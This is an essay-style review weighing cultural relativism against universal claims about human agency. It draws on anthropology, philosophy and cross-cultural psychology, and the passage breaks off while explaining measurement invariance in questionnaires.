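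Relativism is a poor way to protect colonised peoples. If a morality binds only the people who hold it, a colonial power that believes in civilising foreigners isn't making a moral mistake by its own standards, and its subjects can't appeal to a duty of respect that it doesn't recognise. Herskovits needed at least one universal principle, that nobody should force a people to give up its way of life. Bernard Williams called this attempt to derive universal tolerance from relativism "the anthropologist's heresy".

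In 1999 the members of the American Anthropological Association voted for the *Declaration on Anthropology and Human Rights* (1999), which is very different from the 1947 document. Anthropology News' *AAA Committee for Human Rights Plans Third Declaration* (2014) described it as an implicit response to that document. The 1999 declaration bases rights on a capacity for culture that all humans share. It says people and groups have a right to realise this capacity and to "produce, reproduce and change" the conditions of their lives, so long as they don't diminish the same capacities in others. If a society denies this opportunity to any of its members, the Association has a responsibility to "protest and oppose" it. The right to change the conditions of one's life is close to a right to agency.

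Universalists shouldn't make too much of this reversal, though. The American Anthropological Association attributes it to the growth of human rights in international politics after the Cold War and to anthropologists' campaigns on behalf of vulnerable indigenous peoples. It doesn't mention any discovery about what people need to function, and a majority vote can't establish what they need. In 2020 the Association described human rights as inherent in human existence, but it also called earlier attempts to write them down culture-bound, because those attempts relied on a particular view of how individuals relate to groups.

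### Agency in the mosques of Cairo

Other critics think the concept of agency itself is parochial. If scholars have modelled it on the kind of person Western liberals admire, they may overlook it in everybody else. The anthropologist Saba Mahmood makes this case in *Feminist Theory, Embodiment, and the Docile Agent* (2001), using two years of fieldwork in Cairo.

From 1995 to 1997 she studied women who met in five mosques, some in richer neighbourhoods and some in poorer ones, to teach each other scripture and how to live by it. Such lessons took place in almost every part of the city of eleven million, with audiences of 10 to 500 women, and no central organisation ran the movement. More Egyptian women were teaching Islamic doctrine in mosques than ever before, partly because women had gained more access to schools and jobs. Yet they were trying to become shy, modest, patient and humble,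 virtues that many feminists associate with submission, and they upheld a tradition that often gave men authority over them.

Mahmood thinks feminist scholars who looked for agency among such women mostly looked for resistance. Janice Boddy, for example, studied a healing cult in northern Sudan in which spirits possess women, and interpreted it as a way of limiting men's domination. Mahmood credits this kind of work with correcting an older picture of Arab women as passive, but she objects that these scholars take for granted that all women want to be free from subordination, when that desire has a history like any other. She suggests thinking of agency as a capacity for action that particular relations of subordination create and make possible. A virtuoso pianist, for instance, got her ability by submitting to a teacher and to years of sometimes painful practice, which required her to be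 docile in the old sense of teachable.

A woman called Amal was trying to learn shyness in much the same way. She was outspoken and confident, and didn't feel shy. She believed God required shyness of her, but thought it would be hypocritical to act shy without feeling it. Then she read a verse of the Quran in which a woman walks shyly towards Moses, and realised that shyness was a good deed she could create in herself by acting shy until the feeling followed. Her friend Nama said the veil worked like this too. At first a woman is embarrassed to wear it and people tell her she'll never find a husband, but eventually she feels uncomfortable without it.

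This may seem odd to people who think sincere behaviour has to come from feelings one already has. Mahmood connects the women's view with Aristotle, who taught that people become brave by doing brave things. She also connects it with medieval Muslim thinkers such as al-Ghazali, whom Aristotle influenced and whose exercises the movement still used.

If agency is the capacity to form aims and act on them, Amal has a lot of it. She set herself a difficult goal, worked out a method and stuck to it. She was one of four friends, none of whom came from a devout family, and some of whom had to struggle against their relatives to become devout. Amal was also open to correction. A verse changed her mind about hypocrisy, and women in the movement constantly checked whether their feelings matched their conduct. Mahmood's study is therefore a strong objection to any definition of agency that requires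 resistance or independence. But the objection is about the form agency takes, so it does not refute the invariance claim. If anything, it should make us slower to conclude that a group of obedient people lacks agency.

Mahmood might not welcome this use of her work. She wants to separate agency from the idea of an autonomous will, and she thinks that training shapes a woman's desires as well as her behaviour. Amal came to endorse her shyness through a process designed to make her endorse it, so a sceptic could question how much her endorsement counts. But people who value independence also learned to value it from others. The criterion in SDT is whether a person endorses what she does, and her endorsement can be real even though she learned it.

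Mahmood's conversations about marriage are more relevant to function. Nadia, a primary school teacher who also taught children the Quran at a mosque, had married at 34. A married colleague had just proposed to her friend Iman, who was in her late twenties. Women in the movement generally advised against such marriages, but Nadia told Iman to let the man approach her parents, because life was so hard for single women. People treated them as if they had a disease, and blamed them for being unmarried even though everyone knew that a woman had to wait for a man to propose. Nadia had stopped visiting relatives to avoid their questions.

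According to Nadia, a single woman needed *sabr*, the patience to bear hardship without complaint. *Sabr* might give her courage as a side effect, but in Nadia's view she should practise it because it was right, in happy times as well. Sana, a secular professional woman of about the same age, agreed about how painful it was to be single but thought *sabr* was a passive way of dealing with it. She relied instead on the self-esteem she got from being good at her job.

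Mahmood thinks that both women were exercising agency. Nadia believed that God decides people's circumstances but that they choose how to respond and are accountable for it. Neither woman was able to pursue social reform, so Nadia's patience didn't stop her from doing so any more than Sana's self-esteem enabled her to. Mahmood argues convincingly that patience can take effort and skill. She wasn't trying to measure whether Nadia was better or worse off than Sana, and comparing two people couldn't settle that. The most suggestive detail is that women with such different ideals found the same situation painful. Perhaps having no say over something so important hurts people everywhere, or perhaps the stigma hurt them.

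Mahmood says that she isn't defending cultural relativism, and that showing how a practice makes sense to people does not justify it. But she thinks scholars should find out what a practice means to people before judging it, and should be open to correcting their own views in the process.

### Standards that belong to a way of life

A relativist can accept everything so far and still ask what entitles a universalist to say that someone functions *badly*. The American philosopher Gilbert Harman gave one basis for this question in *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975), where he argued that when we say somebody morally ought to do something, we presuppose an agreement that he shares with us. He imagined a contented employee of Murder, Incorporated, who was raised to respect the other members of the organisation and despise everyone else. Harman thought we could call this man an enemy and try to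 stop him from killing a bank manager, but that it would be a misuse of language to say he morally ought not to do it, because he does not share the agreement that this judgment presupposes. Harman later compared morality with motion. A passenger asleep on a train is moving relative to the track but not relative to her seat, and there is no further fact about whether she is *really* moving.

Harman was talking about obligations, but a relativist could extend the comparison to functioning. The pharmacist might be functioning well relative to a way of life in which a good daughter trusts her parents, and badly relative to one in which an adult runs her own life. If there is no further fact about how well she is functioning, the invariance claim is incomplete rather than false, like a claim about speed that doesn't mention what the speed is relative to.

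This objection does apply to function, and universalists can't answer it by collecting more data of the same kind, but they can make their claim more specific. For example, they can ask whether women who never learned to set their own aims are more often depressed or die younger. The answer doesn't depend on anyone's ideal of a good daughter, and people with very different ideals tend to agree that it is bad to be unable to get out of bed. The relativist has a better case when lacking a capacity worsens some outcomes and improves others. Suppose that leaving big decisions to parents made daughters slightly more anxious but kept them much closer to their families. We could measure both effects perfectly and still not know which daughters were functioning better, because that depends on how much anxiety a close family is worth. Researchers should therefore report such outcomes separately, and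 the invariance claim will be most secure where people who lack a capacity do worse on all of them.

J. David Velleman, in *Foundations for Moral Relativism* (2013), ties standards to ways of life more closely. He points out that what a person can do depends partly on which actions her community recognises. You can't propose marriage in a society that has no practice of proposing. People want their behaviour to make sense to themselves and others, so they draw on a shared stock of actions and reasons, which differs between communities. In a family where nobody has ever turned down a parent's choice of career, relatives might take a daughter's attempt to do so for exhaustion or a tantrum. Velleman thinks there is no perspective outside all these ways of life from which to say that one of them has the correct reasons.

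But Velleman's relativism also has a universal foundation. Communities build different ways of life because people everywhere need to make sense of themselves and each other. Somebody with no idea of what she was doing or why could not take part in any of them, which implies that everyone needs at least a thin kind of agency to function. It doesn't imply that everyone needs to choose her own profession, so Velleman's view supports roughly the same universal claim as Gewirth's.

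### Who decides what people need?

Herskovits's worry about imperialism did not depend on his relativism, and later critics have raised it without appealing to relativism. Alison Jaggar, a feminist philosopher who wants justice for women everywhere, objects in *Reasoning About Well-Being* (2006) mainly to how Nussbaum justifies her list of capabilities. Nussbaum gives weight to people's desires only if they are informed and do not result from intimidation or deprivation. Jaggar points out that this leaves the philosopher to decide whose desires count. If a poor woman says she would rather let her family choose, Nussbaum can attribute this to deprivation, but the method gives the woman no similar chance to correct Nussbaum.

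Jaggar also complains, in *"Saving Amina"* (2005), that Western philosophers concentrate on the harm that other cultures do to women and neglect the harm that Western economic and foreign policy does to the same women. An earlier example of this selective concern is Lord Cromer, who governed Egypt for the British until 1907. He condemned the veil as an obstacle to Egypt's progress, then led a campaign against votes for women in Britain. Interference can also come from within a country. Mahmood reports that the Egyptian government had its employees record the women's mosque lessons and stopped two of the most popular teachers from giving them.

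None of this shows that a claim about needs is false. A colonial doctor who used vaccination as a pretext for searching people's houses could still be right about smallpox. The objection is about what powerful people do with claims about possession, function, form and endorsement, and only indirectly about the claims themselves. But it does give us a reason to be suspicious of the evidence, because people with power are less likely to hear when they are wrong. If they alone decide which questions to ask and which answers to discount, their mistakes can last a long time.

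The "Amina" of Jaggar's title is Amina Lawal, whom an Islamic court in northern Nigeria sentenced to death by stoning in 2002 for having a child outside marriage. Foreigners circulated petitions for her, some of them inaccurate. BAOBAB, the Nigerian women's organisation supporting her appeal, asked for the petitions to stop because they could provoke a backlash. Her lawyers argued within Islamic law, and an Islamic appeal court overturned the sentence in 2003. The case supports Jaggar's complaint about ill-informed outsiders, but it makes it hard to treat opposition to the sentence as a Western import, because the critics who mattered most were Nigerians, many of them Muslims, who knew the tradition well enough to argue with it from inside.

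The philosopher Serene Khader has tried to keep a universal standard while taking these worries seriously. Her *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) is about preferences that people form by adjusting to deprivation or a lack of options.

Khader calls such preferences a problem when they conflict with a person's basic flourishing and that person would probably give them up in better conditions. But she denies that people who have them must lack autonomy, since many are making sensible bargains with bad options. Nadia's advice to Iman looks like a bargain of this kind. She knew the drawbacks of marrying a man who already had a wife, and thought staying single would be worse. Khader wants outsiders to find out whether people are making such bargains by deliberating with them, which gives them a chance to correct the outsiders.

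*Decolonizing Universalism* (2018) argues that feminists need to oppose sexist oppression everywhere but don't need to promote independence or freedom from tradition. A universalist about agency could likewise look for the harm people suffer when they can't form or act on aims, without treating the self-made individual as a model. Someone still has to decide what counts as basic flourishing, which raises Harman's question again. That question is easier to answer for a short list of serious harms than for an ideal of the good life.

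### A relativism with limits

David Wong is a relativist who thinks that human nature rules out many moralities. In *Moral Relativism and Pluralism*, Wong (2023) is especially interested in disagreements between traditions that put relationships and community first and those that put personal autonomy and rights first. He noticed this difference as a Chinese American boy in the Midwest, where family duties weighed less heavily on his friends of European descent than on him. He concludes that there is more than one true morality, but in *Relativism and pluralism in moral epistemology*, Wong (2018) rejects the extreme view that any morality is as justified as any other.

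Wong's *Natural Moralities* (2006), as Christopher Gowans summarizes it in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, starts from the experience of disagreeing with someone, seeing that she is reasonable, and becoming less sure that one's own answer is uniquely right. Wong thinks this happens because the two people share values but rank them differently. He argues that morality's purpose is to promote cooperation and help individuals flourish, and that human nature limits which moralities can do this. Since people are partly selfish, for example, every adequate morality must require some return of good for good. But many moralities meet such requirements, and each group's own priorities determine the rest of its morality.

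One of the requirements is what Wong calls effective agency, the ability to set reasonably clear priorities among one's goals and to act with a reasonable chance of achieving them. Wong is therefore a relativist who accepts something close to the invariance claim. He can call a morality inadequate if it leaves people unable to plan, even if they all endorse it. He can also grant some of what universalists say about openness to correction, because he thinks adequate moralities include accommodation as a value and that we should try to learn from rival moralities when we can.

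Wong also uses effective agency to criticise liberals. Children develop it through close relationships with the people who raise them, so a society that prizes choice has to support families and communities if it wants people who are able to choose.

The limits Wong sets are also open to dispute. He thinks that effective agency depends on a sense of identity that includes self-esteem, which Heine and colleagues suspected was a North American need. Sana relied on self-esteem, but Nadia seems to have planned and acted just as well by relying on patience and God. Gowans raises a similar doubt about selfishness. Mahayana Buddhists believe that everyone can overcome it completely, and Wong's appeal to the sciences of human nature will not persuade those who think that meditation reveals something deeper.

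Gowans also asks what is true for people who belong to several groups. A Confucian family in the United States belongs to a tradition that puts family first and to a society that mostly doesn't. If the pharmacist grew up in such a family, it's unclear from Wong's theory which ranking applies to her.

Universalists might reply that a single morality can explain the same variety if its principles have different results in different circumstances, much as Nussbaum lets each country specify her list. Wong disagrees, because he thinks two groups in the same circumstances could rank values differently without either being mistaken. This disagreement matters a great deal to the theory of moral truth but very little to the invariance claim, since both sides can accept that people need effective agency.

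Wong and universalists can still disagree about how much agency people need and where their ends must come from. The pharmacist puts her family first, and she planned for years to get her degree, so she seems to meet Wong's definition of agency even if she never formed an aim of her own. A universalist may think she is missing something she needs. Wong accepts evidence from psychology and anthropology about what human nature requires, so he would have reason to agree if people like her turned out to do worse even in societies that put family first.

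## Do people in different cultures exercise agency in different ways?

Most experiments on culture and agency compare Americans with people from East or South Asia, or with Americans whose families came from there. They show fairly convincingly that people differ in how they make decisions and in whose wishes they consider. It is harder to say how much these differences affect how well people function, because researchers have mostly measured things like how long a child keeps working on a puzzle.

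### Two models of action

Much of this research began with *Culture and the Self* (1991), in which the psychologists Hazel Markus and Shinobu Kitayama distinguished two ways of thinking about oneself. People with an *independent* self see themselves as separate from others and explain their actions by their own thoughts and feelings. People with an *interdependent* self see themselves as part of their relationships and act with other people's expectations in mind. Markus and Kitayama thought the independent self was typical of North America and Western Europe, and the interdependent self of much of the rest of the world. They wrote that autonomy for interdependent people is "secondary to, and constrained by, the primary task of interdependence".

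In 2003 they extended the distinction to action. In *disjoint* agency, people act from their own preferences and goals. In *conjoint* agency, they respond to the expectations and needs of others and adjust their own wishes to fit. One pharmacist might say she chose her profession because she has always loved chemistry, while a colleague might say she chose it to repay her parents, who had hoped she would. Both women formed an aim and acted on it.

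These terms describe the kinds of action a society endorses, not how much agency its members are able to exercise. Thomas and Markus (2023), in *Enculturating the Science of International Development*, define a society's model of agency as what people there consider "normatively good, moral, or valued action". They also say that people everywhere need to manage both independence and interdependence, so they expect to find a mixture in every society.

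They do reject the idea, which universalists may find attractive, that culture merely covers up an agent who is the same everywhere. They think nobody becomes a person without some culture's ideas and practices. A universalist can agree. Everyone who can set her own aims learned how from somebody, but it could still be true that everyone needs to learn it.

### Puzzles that mothers chose

Iyengar and Lepper (1999) ran the best-known experiment on the subject, reported in *Rethinking the Value of Choice*. They gave anagram puzzles to Anglo-American and Asian American children aged seven to nine in San Francisco. One group chose from six piles of puzzles and picked the colour of their marker. An experimenter they had never met told a second group which puzzles and marker to use. Children in a third group were told that their mothers had made the choice. All three groups worked on the same puzzles.

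The Anglo-American children solved about two and a half times as many anagrams when they chose for themselves as when someone else chose for them. The Asian American children did best when they thought their mothers had chosen, less well when they chose for themselves, and worst when the experimenter chose. One Anglo-American girl was appalled that anyone had asked her mother. An Asian American girl wanted the experimenter to tell her mother that she had followed her instructions.

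In a second study, somewhat older children played a computer game that taught arithmetic and involved trivial choices, such as what to name a spaceship. The Anglo-American children again lost interest when others chose for them, while the Asian American children were most motivated when classmates chose.

The Asian American children seem to have cared a lot about who was choosing. If they had simply liked being told what to do, a stranger's choice would have worked as well as a mother's. Self-determination theorists reply that a child who is glad to do what her mother wants is acting autonomously. The result doesn't seem to require an Asian upbringing. Later researchers gave groups individualistic or collectivistic norms and found that choosing one's own task had different effects depending on the norm.

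This finding may not apply to bigger decisions. All the children lived in the United States, the puzzles took minutes, and little depended on them. A girl who is happy to do anagrams her mother picked may not want her mother to pick her husband. Every child in the study also presumably knew how to choose a puzzle, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to people who never learn to choose.

### What counts as a choice in India?

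In six studies, Savani, Markus and Conner (2008), in *Let your preference be your guide*, found that North Americans' choices matched their personal preferences more closely than middle-class Indians' choices did. Savani, Wadhwa and colleagues (2015), in *When norms loom larger than the self*, suggest that Indians are more motivated to comply with norms against consulting only one's own tastes. They found that Americans also thought most people would disapprove of doing so. If they are right, the two countries differ less in the norms people perceive than in how they act on them.

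*What Counts as a Choice?* (Savani, Markus and colleagues, 2010) reports five further studies of whether people see their actions as choices. Americans were more likely than Indians to describe actions as choices, whether the actions were important or mundane, their own or someone else's. In one study, 90 Americans and 128 Indians recalled either things they had done for themselves or things they had done in response to other people. The Americans described 83% of the things they had done for themselves as choices, and 82% of the things they had done in response to others. The Indians described 61% and 71% as choices. Savani and colleagues concluded that the benefits of giving people as much choice as possible may be limited to North America.

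Attempts to repeat this work have had mixed results. FORRT's *What Counts as a Choice?*, a record kept by an organisation that promotes reproducible research, lists three replications. In the successful one, participants clicked to mark choices, and Indians clicked less often than Americans, with averages very close to the original ones. A student project did not find the expected effect. The third was part of Many Labs 2, a 2018 project in which laboratories around the world repeated well-known psychology experiments. Its 122 participants at Indian universities called 63% of their actions choices whether or not other people were involved, so they did not show the difference that Savani and colleagues had found among Indians. The whole sample of about 3,500 people, however, did show a difference in the same direction, calling 74% of their personal actions and 82% of their interpersonal ones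 choices. FORRT also lists two teams that reanalysed the original data. One mostly got the same result, but the other could reproduce only two of the five claims it checked.

The failure in Many Labs 2 is less damaging than it looks, because the replication tested the difference between two kinds of action, not between Indians and Americans. The 63% figure is also lower than the figure for the whole sample, as the main claim would predict. *A Problem in Theory and More* argues more broadly that the project was badly designed for measuring the influence of culture. It seems reasonable to believe that Indians describe fewer of their actions as choices than Americans do, but to doubt the finer details.

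Somebody who gets up early, packs lunch for her children and takes the bus to avoid the traffic has formed several aims and acted on them, even if she wouldn't say she made any choices. Calling an action a choice seems to be partly a habit. According to *The Paradoxical Consequences of Choice* (2019), some people thought they had a choice even when experimenters had offered them a single option. The habit can also shift quickly. In *The salience of choice fuels independence*, Nanakdewa, Madan and colleagues (2021) ran four studies with 1,288 people in the United States, Singapore and India. Singaporean students who had just recalled some of their choices represented themselves as larger relative to their peers than students who had recalled actions did, and Americans who recalled choices rated themselves as physically stronger.

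Other researchers have looked at what people do instead of how they describe it. In *Are the Motivational Effects of Autonomy-Supportive Conditions Universal?*, Tripathi, Cervone and Savani (2018) recruited 106 Americans of European descent and 106 Indians living in India, nearly all of them men and most of them working for multinational companies. They compared pairs of environmental posters without pay and could stop whenever they liked. One set of instructions was headed "It's your choice!" and invited people to use their own discretion. Another told them what they should look at and that they should reach a sound decision. A third used neutral filler. Emphasising choice made the Americans do more work and the Indians do less, and the difference was so large that the two populations hardly overlapped.

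I would expect an effect of that size from a few sentences of instructions to shrink when somebody repeats the experiment.

In an earlier experiment by the same team, Indians did equally well after reminders of autonomy and of constraint, while Americans did better after reminders of autonomy. Busy professionals in India may also have taken "if you want, you might" to mean that nobody really needed the ratings. The difference would then come from what the instructions conveyed, and wouldn't show that Indians mind running their own lives.

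Tripathi and colleagues also mention an older finding that is more directly about function. In India, unlike in many other countries, employees with more power over their work were less satisfied with their jobs. Perhaps they felt that their bosses were leaving them to do the bosses' work. Lower ambition probably doesn't explain the finding. In a survey of corporate professionals, Tripathi and Cervone (2008) found that Indians and Americans were about equally motivated to achieve, but that Indians connected achievement more strongly with their extended families, co-workers and communities.

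### Can people enjoy doing their duty?

The psychologist Joan Miller and her colleagues found that Indians tended to see helping someone as a moral obligation, while Americans tended to see it as a personal choice that depended partly on whether they liked the person. In one dilemma from her research, a man can bring the rings to his best friend's wedding only by stealing a train ticket. Indians were much more likely than Americans to say he should steal it.

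People with many obligations don't necessarily feel put upon. In *Culture and the Role of Choice in Agency* (2011), Miller and two colleagues asked Americans and Indians how satisfied they would feel, and how much choice they would feel they had, if they helped friends or relatives who strongly expected it. Americans associated strong expectations with less satisfaction and less sense of choice, but Indians did not.

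This is compatible with the finding that Indians describe fewer of their actions as choices, because "choice" can mean either picking between options or doing something willingly. A son who looks after his sick father may do it entirely willingly without ever having considered the alternative. Researchers who ask only about picking between options will miss that willingness.

In *A Sense of Obligation* (2018), Emma Buchtel and colleagues studied obligation in people with Confucian and Western European cultural backgrounds. In the first of three studies, with 529 participants, those with a Western background judged people who acted from obligation more harshly than people who acted because they wanted to. The other two studies, with 200 and 244 participants, used diaries and descriptions of everyday situations. Participants with a Confucian background more often felt that what they had to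 do was also what they wanted to do, and they associated obligation with more positive emotions.

In both groups, though, people felt good about doing what they wanted to do. Universalists can fairly cite this result, which they would predict, and relativists the differences in how obligation feels. Neither result is evidence about people who have obligations but no wishes of their own. If a daughter usually wants to do what duty requires, an observer can't easily tell whether she is happy because she does her duty or because she does what she wants.

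### Changing oneself instead of the world

A man whose neighbour plays loud music every evening could ask her to turn it down, or he could learn to like it. In 1982 the psychologists Fred Rothbaum, John Weisz and Samuel Snyder called changing the world to fit one's wishes *primary control* and changing oneself to fit the world *secondary control*. Two years later, Weisz, Rothbaum and Thomas Blackburn argued that Americans put more emphasis on primary control and Japanese people on secondary control.

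Beth Morling, Kitayama and Yuri Miyamoto found some support for this in 2002, when they asked Americans and Japanese people to recall times when they had influenced their surroundings and times when they had adjusted to them. Americans remembered more examples of influencing, and more recent ones, while Japanese participants remembered more examples of adjusting. Influencing tended to make people feel effective, and adjusting tended to make them feel close to others.

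Psychologists disagree about whether adjusting is a way of exercising agency. Jutta Heckhausen and Richard Schulz argued in 1995 that people everywhere put primary control first, and use secondary control mainly to maintain their ability and motivation to act on the world. Critics replied that this treated a Western preference as a law of development. Others have doubted that secondary control is control at all. Morling and Sharrilyn Evered proposed in 2006 that it is better understood as accepting a situation and adjusting oneself to fit it.

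The Japanese psychologist Hiroshi Azuma objected in 1984 that secondary control covers several different things, and this seems to be the cause of the trouble. A man who practises listening to the music until he enjoys it is pursuing an aim he set himself, much as Amal did when Mahmood watched her learn to be shy. Another man, who stops caring after years of complaining without result, may have given up on having aims, at least about music. Both would agree with a questionnaire item like "I accept things I can't change". A researcher could tell them apart by finding out what each would do if the neighbour started playing at midnight.

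Cultures also seem to differ in how far people regard restraint as a choice. Wente and colleagues (2016) found that children in the United States were more inclined than children in China to say that people can choose to hold back from doing what they want. The American children also more often explained their answers by saying that people decide such things for themselves. The questions were about what people can choose to do, not how the children behaved, so the results don't show that the Chinese children were worse at holding back.

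Albert Bandura distinguished personal, proxy and collective agency, and thought that arguments about whether other cultures value agency usually overlooked the last two. In *Social Cognitive Theory in Cultural Context* (2002), he argued that all three depend on a belief in efficacy, the belief that one's efforts can produce results. Villagers who think their village can't get anything done won't bother to dig a well together. A daughter who relies on her parents to find her a job must believe that they can do it and that she can persuade them to try. On Bandura's account, such beliefs matter everywhere, though cultures differ in how people acquire them and what they use them for.

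Some of his evidence came from Christopher Earley, who trained managers in the United States, Hong Kong and mainland China. The more collectivistic managers benefited most from information about how well their group could do, and the more individualistic ones from information about how well they could do as individuals. In both cases, managers with stronger beliefs in efficacy performed better. Training experiments are useful here because a survey that finds a correlation between belief and success doesn't show which caused the other. People often believe they are good at something because they have already done it well.

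Bandura's reply works well against the claim that agency is a purely Western concern. It gives less support to the claim that each person must set her own aims, because someone can have a strong belief in efficacy while working hard for a goal her elders set.

### Closeness and deference

The Turkish psychologist Çiğdem Kağıtçıbaşı thought that Markus and Kitayama's distinction ran two questions together. One is how close people are to others, and the other is whether they govern themselves or others govern them. In *Autonomy and Relatedness in Cultural Context* (2005), she argued that the answers can vary separately, which gives four kinds of self. (Her "autonomy" means governing oneself, and her "heteronomy" means having others govern one.)

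| | Separate from others | Close to others |
|---|---|---|
| Governs herself | Autonomous-separate: her parents brought her up to be self-reliant | Autonomous-related: her parents were warm and set rules, but encouraged her to make decisions |
| Others govern her | Heteronomous-separate: her parents gave her orders and little affection | Heteronomous-related: her parents expected both loyalty and obedience |

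The table is useful because people who argue about individualism tend to think only of the top left and bottom right cells. A woman who phones her mother every day and makes her own decisions belongs in the top right. She would puzzle both an American who thinks growing up means moving away and a relative who thinks a close family has to be obedient.

Kağıtçıbaşı also had a theory about why families differ. Poor farming families rely on their children for work and for support in old age, so a child who goes her own way threatens the whole family. When such families move to cities and become better educated, they need their children's money less but still want their affection. Their children also have to make decisions at school and at work that parents can't make for them. She therefore expected many families to move towards the top right of the table rather than towards the Western pattern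 of separateness.

She thought autonomy and relatedness were both basic human needs. But her explanation of why families change could be uncomfortable for universalists, because it implies that obedience worked reasonably well for families in one kind of economy and stopped working in another. Obedience may, however, have worked for the family and been bad for the child.

Later surveys have made the contrast between East and West look even cruder. In *Beyond the "East–West" Dichotomy* (2016), Vivian Vignoles and a large international team surveyed 2,924 students in 16 countries and then 7,279 adults from 55 cultural groups in 33 countries. They found seven separate ways in which people can be more or less independent, which people in different parts of the world combined differently. For example, someone can make her own decisions but rely on others for help, or express her opinions freely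 while putting her family's interests first. In a 2022 follow-up, Kuba Krys and colleagues concluded that Latin Americans hold collectivist values at least as strongly as East Asians do, yet see themselves as independent in most respects at least as much as Westerners do.

Thomas and Markus accept that interdependence comes in many forms. In East Asia it often involves modesty and deference, whereas in honour cultures in the Middle East people may assert themselves to protect their group and punish those who break its norms. Agency also varies within countries. In *When Choice Does Not Equal Freedom*, Stephens, Fryberg and Markus (2010) proposed that working-class life in the United States encourages conjoint agency, because people with less money and status must adjust to others more. In a later experiment, new university students read a welcome letter that emphasised either personal initiative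 or community. Working-class students did worse than middle-class students on a set of tasks after reading about initiative, but the gap closed when the letter was about community.

If Latin Americans are as independent as Westerners, and working-class Americans resemble Indians in some ways, a comparison of American and Indian professionals can't stand for a comparison of the West with everyone else.

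### Programmes that assume an independent agent

Most of the studies so far measured motivation or attitudes. Development programmes can provide better evidence because researchers can randomly assign people to them and see whether their lives improve. Thomas and Markus think that many such programmes fail because their designers assume participants want to get ahead as individuals. In a study of thousands of online learners, picturing personal goals and planning how to overcome obstacles helped Americans persist but had no effect on students in India or China.

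In Niger, Thomas and colleagues randomly assigned women in a national welfare programme to one of two brief interventions or to neither. The first group watched a film about an entrepreneur who succeeded through planning, innovation and competition, and then did an exercise about their own goals. The second group watched a film about an entrepreneur who asked her elders for advice, made decisions with her husband and shared what she knew with other women. They then did an exercise about how their goals would help their families and villages. A year later, only the second group had better food security and business results than women who received neither intervention.

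Food security matters to people whatever their ideals are, so this is stronger evidence than time spent on puzzles. It fits the view that agency should take a form that suits the place. But the second film also showed elders and a husband supporting a woman's business, which may have given participants a practical idea of how to get permission. Since nobody ran the same trial in a country where people are more independent, we can't tell whether the second approach would have worked there. Thomas and Markus say there have been few direct comparisons of this kind.

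Other trials suggest that the consequences of acting alone depend on how other people react. In northern Nigeria, giving cash to individual women increased reports of sexual violence by their partners by 6 percentage points. Where the whole village also took part in a programme to improve livelihoods, these reports fell by 13 points. In India, business counselling helped women only if they could bring a friend, and it helped most where restrictions on women were strictest.

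Programmes need not defer to whatever a community appears to value, because even people who have lived there all their lives can misjudge what others think. In Saudi Arabia, many husbands underestimated how many other men supported women working outside the home. When researchers told them the true figures, their wives became more likely to apply for jobs.

Acting as a group can also go badly. Thomas and Markus describe people in Sudan at high risk of starvation who gave their food rations to their chief to share out, and whole communities slowly starved. They blame the aid programme for targeting individuals, and sharing may well have made sense for people who would need their neighbours' help in the next famine. But the rations were still too small to feed everyone, even though people endorsed sharing them.

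The women in Niger who benefited still had goals. In their exercise, they were asked first about their goals for the future, then about how those goals would help others and whom they could ask for advice. The trial compared two ways of encouraging women to set and pursue goals, so it can't show how well a woman would get by if she never set any.

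## How can researchers tell whether they have measured the same thing in two cultures?

Randomised trials like the one in Niger are rare, and most of the evidence on whether people need autonomy comes from questionnaires. Researchers in several countries ask people how free they feel and how satisfied they are with their lives, then check whether those who feel freer are also more satisfied. The results mean little unless the questions measure the same thing in each country. A questionnaire has *measurement invariance* if its items relate to the thing measured in the same way in each group. Measurement invariance is different from the invariance claim, which is about what people need. A questionnaire could measure the same thing in every country and still show that people in some countries do well without autonomy.

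### What goes into an answer

*Context Matters*, a study of university music students, quotes an item from a widely used scale of psychological needs: "Most of the things I do, feel like 'I have to'". Agreeing is supposed to indicate a lack of autonomy. But Buchtel and her colleagues found that people with a Confucian background more often wanted to do what they had to do. Someone who feels this way could agree with the item while fully endorsing how they spend their day, so researchers would learn less about their autonomy from that answer than from the same answer given by someone else.

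Researchers describe the problem with a simple model of how a person answers an item:

x = τ + λξ + ε

The answer is x, and the trait researchers want to measure, such as autonomy, is ξ (xi). The starting level τ (tau) is the expected answer from someone who scores zero on the trait. The loading λ (lambda) is how much the answer rises when the trait rises by one unit. The error ε (epsilon) is everything else that affects the answer, such as misreading the question. A Fahrenheit thermometer differs from a Celsius one in both τ and λ, because it reads 32 at 0°C and rises by 1.8 for every degree Celsius.

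Suppose the true average level of autonomy is 3 in every culture, and that well-being really rises by 0.4 for each extra unit of autonomy. If we set error to zero, we can work out what researchers would see when people in different cultures answer differently:

| How people answer | τ | λ | Average answer | Rise in well-being per point on the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0.4 |
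| Modestly | −0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| With a weaker loading | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| With a weaker loading and a higher start | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.8 |

In the second row, people rate themselves half a point too low out of modesty. They look less autonomous than they are, but the slope stays the same because everyone's answer drops by the same amount. In the third row, an extra unit of autonomy raises the answer by only half a point. One point on the questionnaire therefore represents two units of autonomy, so well-being seems to rise twice as fast per point, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that autonomy matters twice as much there. The last row is the most misleading because the averages match exactly but the slope is still wrong.

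The invariance claim is about slopes, meaning whether people who have less of something do worse. To compare slopes between cultures, researchers need equal loadings, but not equal averages or intercepts. If Japanese people rate themselves as less autonomous than Americans do, for instance, that is not evidence for or against the claim.

Part of the universalist case doesn't depend on equal loadings. As long as the loading is positive, a real slope of 0.4 will show up as a positive number of some size, so researchers can find that autonomy and well-being go together in each country even if the loadings differ. They need equal loadings to compare the sizes of the slopes. Critics who say that agency does more good in some places than in others are making that comparison, so they have at least as much reason to care about loadings as universalists do.

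The loading for well-being also affects the measured slope. If people's answers about well-being rise by only half a point for each real unit, a true slope of 0.4 will look like 0.2. Random error in the autonomy answers can also lower the slope. If the error varies as much as autonomy itself does, the slope in the first row falls from 0.4 to 0.2, although nothing about the people has changed. Statistical models can correct for this kind of error when a scale has several items, but simply averaging the answers does not.

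### Three levels of invariance

Nobody can observe τ and λ directly. But if several items all reflect autonomy, people's answers to them should rise and fall together, and researchers can estimate the loadings from how closely they do so. The usual method is multiple-group confirmatory factor analysis, in which researchers fit the model in all countries at once and see how much worse it fits when they force the countries to share the same values. Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, set out the levels that researchers test in turn:

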